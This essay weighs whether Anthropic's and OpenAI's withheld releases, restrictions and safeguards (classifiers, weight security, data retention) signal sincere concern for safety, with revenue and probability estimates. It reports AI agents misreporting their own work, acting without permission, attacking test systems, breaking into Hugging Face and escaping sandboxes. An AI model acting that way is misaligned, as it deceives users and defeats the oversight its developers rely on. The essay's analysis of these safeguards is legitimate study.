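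Both explanations date from after ChatGPT, so neither proves what Anthropic was thinking in 2022. But Anthropic did not advertise its restraint at the time, and the 2023 explanation takes up two sentences in a very long essay. A company that held back Claude to win admiration would presumably have told more people. The decision still had some private benefit, because some of Anthropic's early funders, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, cared about AI risk and could have heard about it. Perrigo found that many people in the AI safety community later treated the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money, and some came to believe that the company would never advance the frontier.

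It is harder to tell what a company with purely commercial motives would have done. A start-up with a better chatbot than anything on the market would normally be eager to show it off. But Amodei describes the model as "an early version", and a company of 50 people with no product would have needed time to build an interface, arrange computing capacity and deal with abuse. OpenAI turned its chatbot into a product in about two weeks, but it had been selling access to its models since 2020.

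The table shows how much the sacrifice depends on these unknowns. It assumes that training finished at the end of May or August 2022 and that a commercial Anthropic would have needed two or six months to prepare a launch.

| Training finished | Preparation | Commercial launch | Head start over ChatGPT | Delay due to restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 2 months | End of July 2022 | 4 months | 7½ months |
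| May 2022 | 6 months | End of November 2022 | None | 3½ months |
| August 2022 | 2 months | End of October 2022 | 1 month | 4½ months |
| August 2022 | 6 months | End of February 2023 | None | 2 weeks |

In two of the four rows, Anthropic would not have beaten ChatGPT even if it had tried.

Anthropic's finances also made waiting easier in the summer of 2022 than in the following winter. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency firm FTX had invested $500m in Anthropic that spring, so Anthropic had no urgent need for revenue. FTX collapsed in November, ending any hope of more money from it. Anthropic acted roughly as a commercial lab might have, taking its time in July and starting to hurry in December.

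Withholding a model was also more common in mid-2022 than it now appears. Google had not released LaMDA. OpenAI had two chat projects under way, according to a 2026 Reuters report in Daily Sabah, and at one point considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. An observer who gives a commercial lab only a 0.2 chance of waiting may be assuming that labs in 2022 behaved as they did in 2023. If a sincere lab has a 0.7 chance of waiting and a commercial lab has a 0.2 chance, the likelihood ratio is 3.5, and an observer who starts at even odds moves to a 78% probability that the lab is sincere. Raising the commercial lab's chance to 0.4 cuts the ratio to 1.75 and the probability to 64%. Even at 64%, Claude's delay is the best evidence of the four cases, mainly because Anthropic had fewer commercial reasons to wait than Google did and publicized its delay less than OpenAI had with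 GPT-2.

### Did Claude hasten ChatGPT?

Claude affected the race even while Anthropic kept it secret. According to the same Daily Sabah report, which relies on four people familiar with the matter, rumours of the chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as they could. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30.

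NDTV quotes Amodei as estimating that "probably the world gained a few months" from the decision to withhold Claude. That is plausible if the alternative was launching Claude in late summer. If the alternative was never training Claude, the world may have lost a few months, because OpenAI might have waited until March without the rumours about Claude.

A leak that Anthropic did not foresee should not change how its motives are judged, since it gave up the same expected revenue either way. But Anthropic and OpenAI drew on the same small pool of people, so a lab whose main aim was to avoid a race should have expected a leak. Withholding a model is also a milder form of restraint than not building it, because the lab still has a stronger system to study and improve. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei had argued for a similar approach inside OpenAI after GPT-2, saying that the company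 should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately.

### The CSET comparison and the Altman–Toner dispute

CSET's October 2023 report used the GPT-4 system card and Anthropic's delayed release of Claude as its two main examples of how AI companies signal that they take safety seriously. It described the system card as a real effort at disclosure but an unsuccessful signal, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT had prompted competitors to rush, which OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. According to the report, Anthropic had shown that it was willing to avoid such "frantic corner-cutting" by waiting until another company released a similar product.

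The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. It compares a document from OpenAI with a delay by Anthropic, but OpenAI had also delayed GPT-4, for about as long as Anthropic held back Claude if Claude finished training in August. ChatGPT also gave the public little that was technically new. Developers had been able to pay for a closely related model since March 2022, and hardly anyone at OpenAI expected the stir ChatGPT caused. The paper also states that Anthropic's motive was to promote good norms, not to recover the lost revenue later through a larger market share. That may be true, but a costly signal is supposed to provide evidence of the motive, and the delay alone can't establish it.

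Helen Toner, one of the paper's three authors, sat on OpenAI's board. She had also worked for Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, so she had ties to both companies. Futurism, citing The New York Times, reports that Altman reprimanded her in an email. He said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company over a data breach.

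What happened next is disputed. Toner said in a podcast interview, quoted by Fortune (2024), that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* repeats a similar account from The New Yorker, whose source claimed he had played directors off against one another. A person familiar with his view told the magazine that Altman admitted he had been "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board. The directors dismissed him on November 17, 2023, and he returned within days.

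The paper was probably not the main cause of Altman's dismissal. Toner thinks the press has overstated its role, since the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman when he targeted her. Two members of the new board later answered her criticisms in The Economist, citing an outside law firm's review that found no safety concern behind the dismissal. Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, called their reply deeply misleading in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*.

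If Altman's complaint was right, and an unflattering comparison in a think-tank report could hurt OpenAI with a regulator, then by late 2023 a reputation for caution was worth money. A commercial lab deciding whether to withhold a model from then on could therefore expect a larger private benefit from doing so than Anthropic could in 2022.

### A price visible only afterwards

The CSET paper was written almost a year after ChatGPT appeared, when the value of being first was obvious, but it had not been obvious to the people who launched ChatGPT. Willison (2023) quotes a press account of a betting pool at OpenAI on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

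Perrigo wrote in 2024 that the decision to hold back Claude had "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars". In 2026, Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" and thought Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. He would have some reason to put the cost high if he wanted credit for the sacrifice, though he had told Perrigo that the decision was "not totally clear-cut". Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic needed about three years to catch up with OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47bn a year by May 2026 and describes the company as having gained an edge over OpenAI. Someone judging the same decision by its results would have called it ruinous in 2023 and perhaps a modest setback in 2026.

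The relevant loss is the one Anthropic could expect in summer 2022, which can only be estimated within a wide range. Suppose the lead was worth $10bn to Anthropic if chatbots took off, and almost nothing if they did not. If an early launch had a 5% chance of gaining that $10bn, the expected cost of waiting was $500m, as much as FTX had just invested in the company. If the chance was 0.5%, the expected cost was $50m.

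Anthropic's founders expected faster progress in AI than most people did, and Perrigo describes the team as in awe of what it had built, which suggests that they saw a real chance of great success. But OpenAI's staff also believed in rapid progress, had years of experience with customers, and still guessed too low by a factor of at least ten. The evidence supports crediting Anthropic with risking a large loss, but not with knowingly giving up the consumer market.

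From December 2022 on, every lab that delayed a chatbot had a much better idea of what it might be giving up. Anthropic's first decision with that knowledge was to launch Claude within four months. Amodei says the race had begun and waiting could no longer prevent it. This fits his stated reason for having waited earlier, but a commercial lab would have launched then too.

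## Withheld and restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic again held back a working model, saying it was too good at breaking into computers. This time the company could use its own accounts to estimate the lost sales. OpenAI cancelled a launch in September, saying its new model was less trustworthy than its predecessor.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes a general-purpose model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known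 for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run that line five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to get from an ordinary account to complete control of the machine.

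Anthropic gave the model only to members of its Project Glasswing programme. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100m in free usage and gave $4m to open-source security groups. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

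Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to sell models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

Outsiders could check the claims about the model's abilities fairly well. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had already patched the three flaws described above. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let anyone confirm later that a text existed when its hash was published. Several partners had also been using the model for weeks. So the danger was probably real, but a commercial lab with an equally dangerous model might have restricted it for other reasons.

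### What nine weeks cost

On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview on April 7, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes as the first publicly available model in the Mythos class. Mythos Preview had existed for at least several weeks before the announcement, but a commercial lab would also have needed some weeks to prepare a launch. If those two periods roughly cancel out, Anthropic lost nine weeks of general sales because of the restriction.

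The growth rates in Anthropic's S-1 imply revenue of about $4.7bn in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.5bn in the second. Nine weeks of sales come to $3.3bn at the first-quarter rate and $8.0bn at the second-quarter rate. In April, Anthropic probably expected something in between, since it knew it was growing fast but few companies plan for revenue to more than double in three months. The table's figures are again based on the assumption that newer models earn 80% of revenue, and also on the assumption that withholding one model loses a tenth or a quarter of that.

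| Company revenue over nine weeks | Earned by newer models (80%) | Loss at 10% | Loss at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.3bn (first-quarter rate) | $2.6bn | $0.26bn | $0.66bn |
| $8.0bn (second-quarter rate) | $6.4bn | $0.64bn | $1.6bn |

Anthropic therefore gave up between $0.3bn and $1.6bn in revenue, or about $0.1bn to $0.7bn in gross profit at a 44% margin. The free usage adds little, because $100m of it costs about $56m to provide at the same margin, and companies often give large customers free credit anyway.

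A better reputation could have made up for the loss. At the second-quarter rate, 2% more sales for one year would add about $0.4bn in gross profit, the middle of the range. Anthropic had reason to hope for that much because chief security officers responded so well to the restriction.

### Other reasons to restrict the model

Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. If so, the true cost was near the bottom of the range or below it, whatever the motive. But a shortage does not explain which organisations Anthropic let in. A lab that is only short of machines can raise its price, cap usage or run a waiting list. It would be unlikely to use scarce capacity to give free access to dozens of organisations chosen because they maintain important software.

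The cost of running the model is a weaker explanation for restricting access, because Anthropic had already set a price of $125 per million tokens. If that covered the cost of serving a bank, it would have covered the cost of serving anyone else willing to pay it.

A desire for publicity explains Anthropic's announcement of the model better than its delay in releasing it. Anthropic published a technical report on the model without putting the model on general sale, which it had never done before, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Even if labs generally use fear as marketing, Anthropic could have published the same findings, launched the model that week and received nearly as much attention.

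The most plausible commercial motive is that Anthropic wanted to sell to selected customers first. An exclusive preview lets a company win over its most valuable customers, learn what they will pay and charge a high price before a wider launch. This motive would explain JPMorganChase's inclusion and the published price, but it fits less well with the donations or the inclusion of open-source maintainers, who have little money. Anthropic also had no proven commercial model to copy. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the approach a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

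If a sincere lab would have restricted Mythos Preview with probability 0.8 and a commercial lab with probability 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 1.6. An observer who starts at even odds would then put the probability that the lab is sincere at 62%. Someone who thinks the preview was mainly a sales device might put the commercial lab's probability of restricting it at 0.7, which would lower the observer's result to 53%.

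### Fable 5 and the government's order

Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes Mythos as the same model as the next version, Fable 5.1, but with fewer active safety classifiers, the programs that check for dangerous requests and outputs.

A release after only two months could suggest that the danger was never serious. But Anthropic had said in April what it was waiting for, and the public version came with safeguards of the kind it had described. It also kept the less restricted version off general sale. In September it launched Mythos 5.1 only for organisations that it had picked, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). In October it set up three levels of access for security professionals, who have to apply. If the danger had been only an excuse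 for an exclusive preview, Anthropic would have had less reason to keep this up for six months. (It could still have been charging the selected customers more.)

The speed of the release is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the problem. In April it wrote that defending the world's infrastructure "might take years". It also promised to report within 90 days, by July 6, on what Project Glasswing had learned, and it released Fable 5 four weeks before that deadline. Anthropic cannot have thought that the partners had finished their repairs, so it must have relied on its new safeguards. It had released at least one newer Opus model by then, so it may well have tested the safeguards as planned. On balance the release slightly supports the safety account, because Anthropic followed the plan it had announced. The release also means that Anthropic gave up at most nine weeks of sales,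 far less than "no plans for general release" might have led people to expect.

Fable 5 stayed on sale for three days. On June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's statement (quoted in Willison, 2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic considered filtering users by nationality technically unworkable, according to *Claude Fable 5 Update* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available.

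Fable 5 was still offline ten days later. By September 1, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 to the public, so customers went without a model of this class for between ten days and about eleven and a half weeks.

The revenue that Anthropic lost through the order is not evidence about its sincerity, because a purely commercial lab would have obeyed too. The order is only weak evidence about Fable 5's safeguards and whether Anthropic released the model too early, because the government gave no detailed reasons and was also in dispute with Anthropic that year over military uses of its models.

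The suspension does help estimate what the earlier delay cost. Between April and June, the public could use a Mythos-class model for only three days and perhaps part of the last week of June, yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter. Its older models were evidently selling very well without Mythos, which suggests the true loss was in the lower half of the range. Anthropic could not have known the final figure in April, but it would have known how much of its computing capacity was in use.

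### When restriction became normal

In late June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, so Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview earlier without any such request. After June, a lab that restricted a powerful model might have been obeying officials or trying to pre-empt them.

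OpenAI planned similar restrictions for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. In tests by experts, Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI planned to release the model soon but to offer its most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and later to a wider programme for defenders. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

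By the time OpenAI restricted its release, a commercial lab would probably have done the same, because Anthropic and the government had already made restriction the expected course. If a commercial lab had a 0.8 probability of restricting the release and a sincere lab had a 0.9 probability, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. OpenAI's restriction may have protected people just as well as Anthropic's, but it is weaker evidence of the lab's sincerity.

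### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had already slowed its work that summer, after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold until August 28 and expanded its monitoring, which added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

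OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but called off the launch on September 28. Zeff (2026) first reported the cancellation in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The new model wrote better than its predecessors and could finish harder tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

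Product quality is part of the explanation, since both faults would have bothered customers. A business cannot rely on an agent that misreports its own work. OpenAI also lost fairly little by waiting, because GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and two related models, Sol and Luna, had launched the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Still, a lab that cared only about sales could have released the model with a warning, or offered it just for writing, where an agent's overreach matters less.

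OpenAI had also made the regression hard to hide. Four weeks earlier, it had publicly called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best kept to what people intended. In one set of tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time when it was supposed to be solving an assigned task, while Astra had never tried. Customers and journalists would have compared GPT-6.1 with Astra.

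Legal exposure gave OpenAI another reason to wait. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had recently disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases entering government websites without authorisation. In August, TechSpot reported, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments. OpenAI could expect lawsuits in September, though it may not have expected this one. If it had released GPT-6.1 and an agent had then caused damage, its own test results would have shown that it knew about the problem.

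Reputation also mattered. The day after the cancellation, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House event for AI executives, whose companies faced new pressure to answer for misuse of their models. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. An October launch would have undercut both men. But the cancellation was also awkwardly timed, because Altman was due to open OpenAI's annual developer conference on the same day as the White House event.

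These motives overlap too much to separate exactly, but a rough estimate can start from the same test results without the break-in at Hugging Face. A commercial lab might then have shelved the model with probability 0.3, mostly because of its quality. With the legal and reputational risk that the break-in added, 0.6 seems more realistic. If a sincere lab would have shelved the model with probability 0.85 either way, the break-in lowers the likelihood ratio from 2.8 to 1.4. An observer who started at even odds would then put the probability that the lab is sincere at 59%, rather than 74% without the break-in. On these figures, legal and reputational risk made up about half of the commercial case for shelving the model.

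### What OpenAI lost

Beaumont wrote that OpenAI had delayed the model, while Zeff wrote that it was scrapping the release to concentrate on the safety of future models. OpenAI's own account in November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, was closer to Beaumont's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises it as saying that the company had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI acknowledged that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases.

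GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and OpenAI had published the model's risk ratings by November 18. OpenAI therefore went without an improved model for at most seven weeks if it would otherwise have launched GPT-6.1 on October 1, or under three weeks if it had been aiming for the end of October.

GPT-6.1 would have replaced a model that was only about a month old, so it would probably have added less revenue than Mythos. If it would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 2% to 10%, seven weeks without it would have cost 0.3% to 1.3% of a year's revenue. By the same measure, withholding Mythos Preview cost Anthropic 1.4% to 3.5%. If OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1, it also wasted some of the money spent on training, although it had spent that money before it found the faults and may have used some of the work in GPT-6.2.

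A separate pause may have set OpenAI back more than shelving GPT-6.1 did. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Losing eleven days of training can delay every later model, rather than just one product. But a lab with only commercial motives would also have wanted to fix its own security failure before a worse one happened.

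### Comparing the two decisions

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| How the public found out | Anthropic announced it | The Wall Street Journal reported it and OpenAI confirmed it the same day |
| Who could check the reason | More than 50 organisations with access, plus the maintainers of the faulty software | OpenAI's staff and perhaps some outside testers |
| Wait for a comparable public model | Nine weeks | Seven weeks at most |
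| Revenue lost, as a share of a year's sales | 1.4% to 3.5% | 0.3% to 1.3% |
| Observer's belief in sincerity, starting at 50% | 62% | 59% |

The two results are too close to rank the labs, given how rough the probabilities are. Anthropic gave up more and offered better evidence for its reason. But that reason also advertised the product, because a model that can break into any major operating system is very capable. OpenAI had to admit that its new model misled users more than the old one did. That admission was unflattering, which makes OpenAI's reason easier to believe even though outsiders had little chance to check it.

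Both decisions helped rivals. Anthropic's gave them nine weeks without competition from a Mythos-class model on the open market, and the announcement showed them that such a model was possible. Less than five months later, OpenAI rated one of its own models as critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's decision mainly helped Anthropic. Futurum Group found that even on OpenAI's own figures, Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on an index of coding ability. Without GPT-6.1, OpenAI had to wait longer for a chance to close that gap.

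On November 30, OpenAI asked for rules that would spread this burden across the industry. *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said that its pause in training had hurt it competitively and that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. A sincere lab would want shared rules for that reason, but so would a commercially motivated lab that had already paused and wanted its rivals to do the same.

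Anthropic had taken a different position in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. If Anthropic was right, a pause would have cost it money without making anyone safer, so even a sincere lab would have carried on. But outsiders could not test that claim as they had tested the flaws that Mythos Preview found, and both companies were preparing to sell shares. Anthropic's refusal to pause is therefore slight evidence against its sincerity, and an observer who treats its April decision as evidence of sincerity should also take this refusal into account.

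## Safeguards imposed at launch

Labs usually sell a dangerous model with safeguards instead of withholding it. A safeguard costs less per month than withholding the model, but the lab keeps paying for it as long as people use the model. Anthropic took on these costs with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### What ASL-3 required

The RSP reserved ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company met the standard for Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3.

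The deployment safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers, which were separate language models that could stop an answer once it entered a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. They were not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, because the experts Anthropic consulted thought most of the danger came from help with long projects over many exchanges. Anthropic also ran slower checks on past conversations, paid outside researchers to report ways around the classifiers, and exempted some vetted organisations from the blocks.

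Anthropic also had to protect the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without any classifiers. It introduced more than 100 security controls. An employee who needed the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are very large files, this limit made them slow to steal. About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% that the standard had anticipated.

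### "Precautionary and provisional"

Anthropic called the step a "precautionary and provisional action" in a statement quoted in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025). It was precautionary because Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. The model had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on weapons-related tests, and the company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the protections. The step was provisional because Anthropic might remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Anthropic wanted to have them ready before a model definitely needed them, and to start finding their faults early.

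The precaution was less voluntary than it sounds. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the RSP also required the higher standard when the company had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic was therefore following its own rule. But it also judged its own compliance, as Lovely points out. A commercial lab could have declared Opus 4 safely below the threshold, and outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong. (Some of Anthropic's outside testers had reported that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before, so a flat denial would have carried some risk.)

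The word "provisional" would have let Anthropic drop the safeguards easily, but it kept them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that it had put ASL-3 classifiers on all its recent frontier models, though by then the classifiers cost far less to run.

### The price of the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., January 2025) reported the first figures on how much extra computing and how many extra refusals the safeguards cause. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The sample came from users of the free and Pro versions of Claude's app, so it is little guide to the refusal rate at a biotechnology company whose staff routinely ask about pathogens.

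These figures are probably too high for Opus 4. In May, Anthropic described the extra computing only as "moderate" and said it had significantly reduced false alarms since the research stage.

At an estimated 2026 gross margin of 44%, Anthropic spends 56 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. If all of that went on computing, a 23.7% increase in computing would cost about 13 cents per dollar of revenue. If Opus 4 earned a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.585bn, the classifiers would have cost up to $150m a year. That is 3.3% of Anthropic's total revenue, close to the top of the range for withholding Mythos Preview. The refusals would have cost only about $4m if revenue fell in proportion. Losing a few large life sciences customers would have cost more, but Anthropic could offer them exemptions.

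A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that needs much less compute. A simple detector screens every exchange by reading the model's internal activity. The model has to compute this activity anyway, so the screening adds almost no compute. The detector passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. The table's last column assumes that the previous generation added the same 23.7% as the first paper's system.

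| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Cost per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | $13.30 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | $19.90 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | $3.70 |
| Internal detector first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | $0.46 |

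The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the old safeguard's cost, so the new safeguard adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. It was also the hardest to defeat. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight test questions.

The better safeguard is weaker evidence of sincerity because it costs less. When the classifiers cost up to 13 cents per dollar, a commercial lab would have had to think hard about running them. At half a cent, nearly any lab would run them to guard against a disaster that could ruin the company. If a sincere lab would have protected Opus 4 this way with probability 0.85 and a commercial lab with probability 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 1.7. For a model released in 2026, 0.98 and 0.9 seem more realistic, which gives a ratio of about 1.1.

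Even the 2025 decision looks a little less costly given what Anthropic could expect at the time. The company was already working on better classifiers when it launched Opus 4, so it could hope that the high cost would be temporary. But publishing the cheaper method is slight evidence of sincerity, because rivals could copy it and save the same money.

### Security and the change of May 14

Anthropic said that its new rules for reviewing code did not significantly slow its engineers. Other controls, such as asking a colleague for permission to use the weights, must have taken some time. If security slowed research by 2%, the next model would have arrived about a week late, assuming it took a year to develop. A week's delay in 2025 would have cost roughly $7m to $18m in revenue, on the earlier assumptions.

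Anthropic acknowledged that many of the controls followed the practice of other security-conscious organisations, so a commercial lab would probably have paid for much of the programme too.

Eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. Anthropic (2026) calls the revision minor in its RSP change log. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled staff working for a foreign government. From May 14, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A footnote defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. At an AI company, that could include much of the technical staff.

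Defending against those people is probably the most burdensome part of security. A lab would have to check what its researchers do each time they handle the weights, or cut those machines off from the internet, and either would slow research far more than a security key does. The revised standard kept the controls that a commercial lab would most want anyway. It may also have weakened protection against outsiders, since a criminal who takes over a researcher's account gets that researcher's access.

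Anthropic may have discovered that it could not meet the old wording in time, or it may have met the wording already and wanted to make the policy clearer. Outsiders cannot tell which. If complying would have delayed Opus 4 by two months, the change saved about $60m to $150m in revenue, possibly as much as the classifiers cost in a year. A commercial lab would have found ASL-3 easier to accept on those terms. Raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the likelihood ratio from 1.7 to 1.4, and an observer who started at even odds would end at 59% instead of 63%. (Lovely's main complaint was about a different change, the loss of a promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3.)

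A year later the standard still had a gap. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such attackers were prioritizing this, and it was still developing protections against them. A commercial lab would have been reluctant to admit this publicly shortly before selling shares, although legal advice might have pushed it to do so.

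### When rivals did the same

OpenAI adopted comparable biology safeguards in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It too did so as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had reached an early-warning level in tests of whether it could help with weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's engineering was also similar. Cunningham and colleagues note that it used a fast filter to pick out conversations about biology, then ran a check on them that used more computing power.

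When three competitors take much the same step within three months, the step is weak evidence of how they differ. All three may be sincere, or all three may have feared the same lawsuits and regulators. The shared timing also makes it more plausible that a purely commercial lab would have protected Opus 4, which is another reason to prefer 0.6 to 0.5.

Anthropic still deserves slightly more credit for moving first. In May it risked losing biologists to competitors that refused fewer questions, and it could not be sure any of them would follow. By August the risk was smaller, because customers annoyed by Claude's refusals would have met similar ones elsewhere. If a sincere lab had a 0.9 probability of adopting the safeguards at that point and a commercially motivated lab had a 0.75 probability, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2.

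### Fable 5 and the customers' data

Fable 5 launched with much broader classifiers than Opus 4, covering cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. When they trigger in Claude's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that this happens in under 5% of sessions. That could be up to a hundred times the refusal rate of the latest ASL-3 classifiers, though a weaker answer inconveniences users less than no answer. Anthropic admitted that it had favoured coverage over precision so that it could launch sooner. The false alarms therefore resulted partly from a decision that brought earlier sales, and a lab motivated only by profit might have made the same decision.

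The data rule was harder to explain as a commercial decision. From June 9, Anthropic kept all prompts and answers from Mythos-class models for 30 days, including those of business customers whose contracts had promised zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a question hoping one gets through. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system had flagged a possible harm, and Anthropic logged each access.

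Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of its data retention rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026), an article in The Batch. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, refused to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed the benchmark's private questions. In an August risk report quoted in the article, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and acknowledged that it could lose business unless its competitors adopted a similar one.

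That report came two months after the rule, so it is imperfect evidence of what Anthropic expected in June. But Anthropic's RSP change log records that by April the company had completed an internal study of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It had time to consider how banks and hospitals would react, and the study suggests that the safety reason was not just an excuse invented for the launch.

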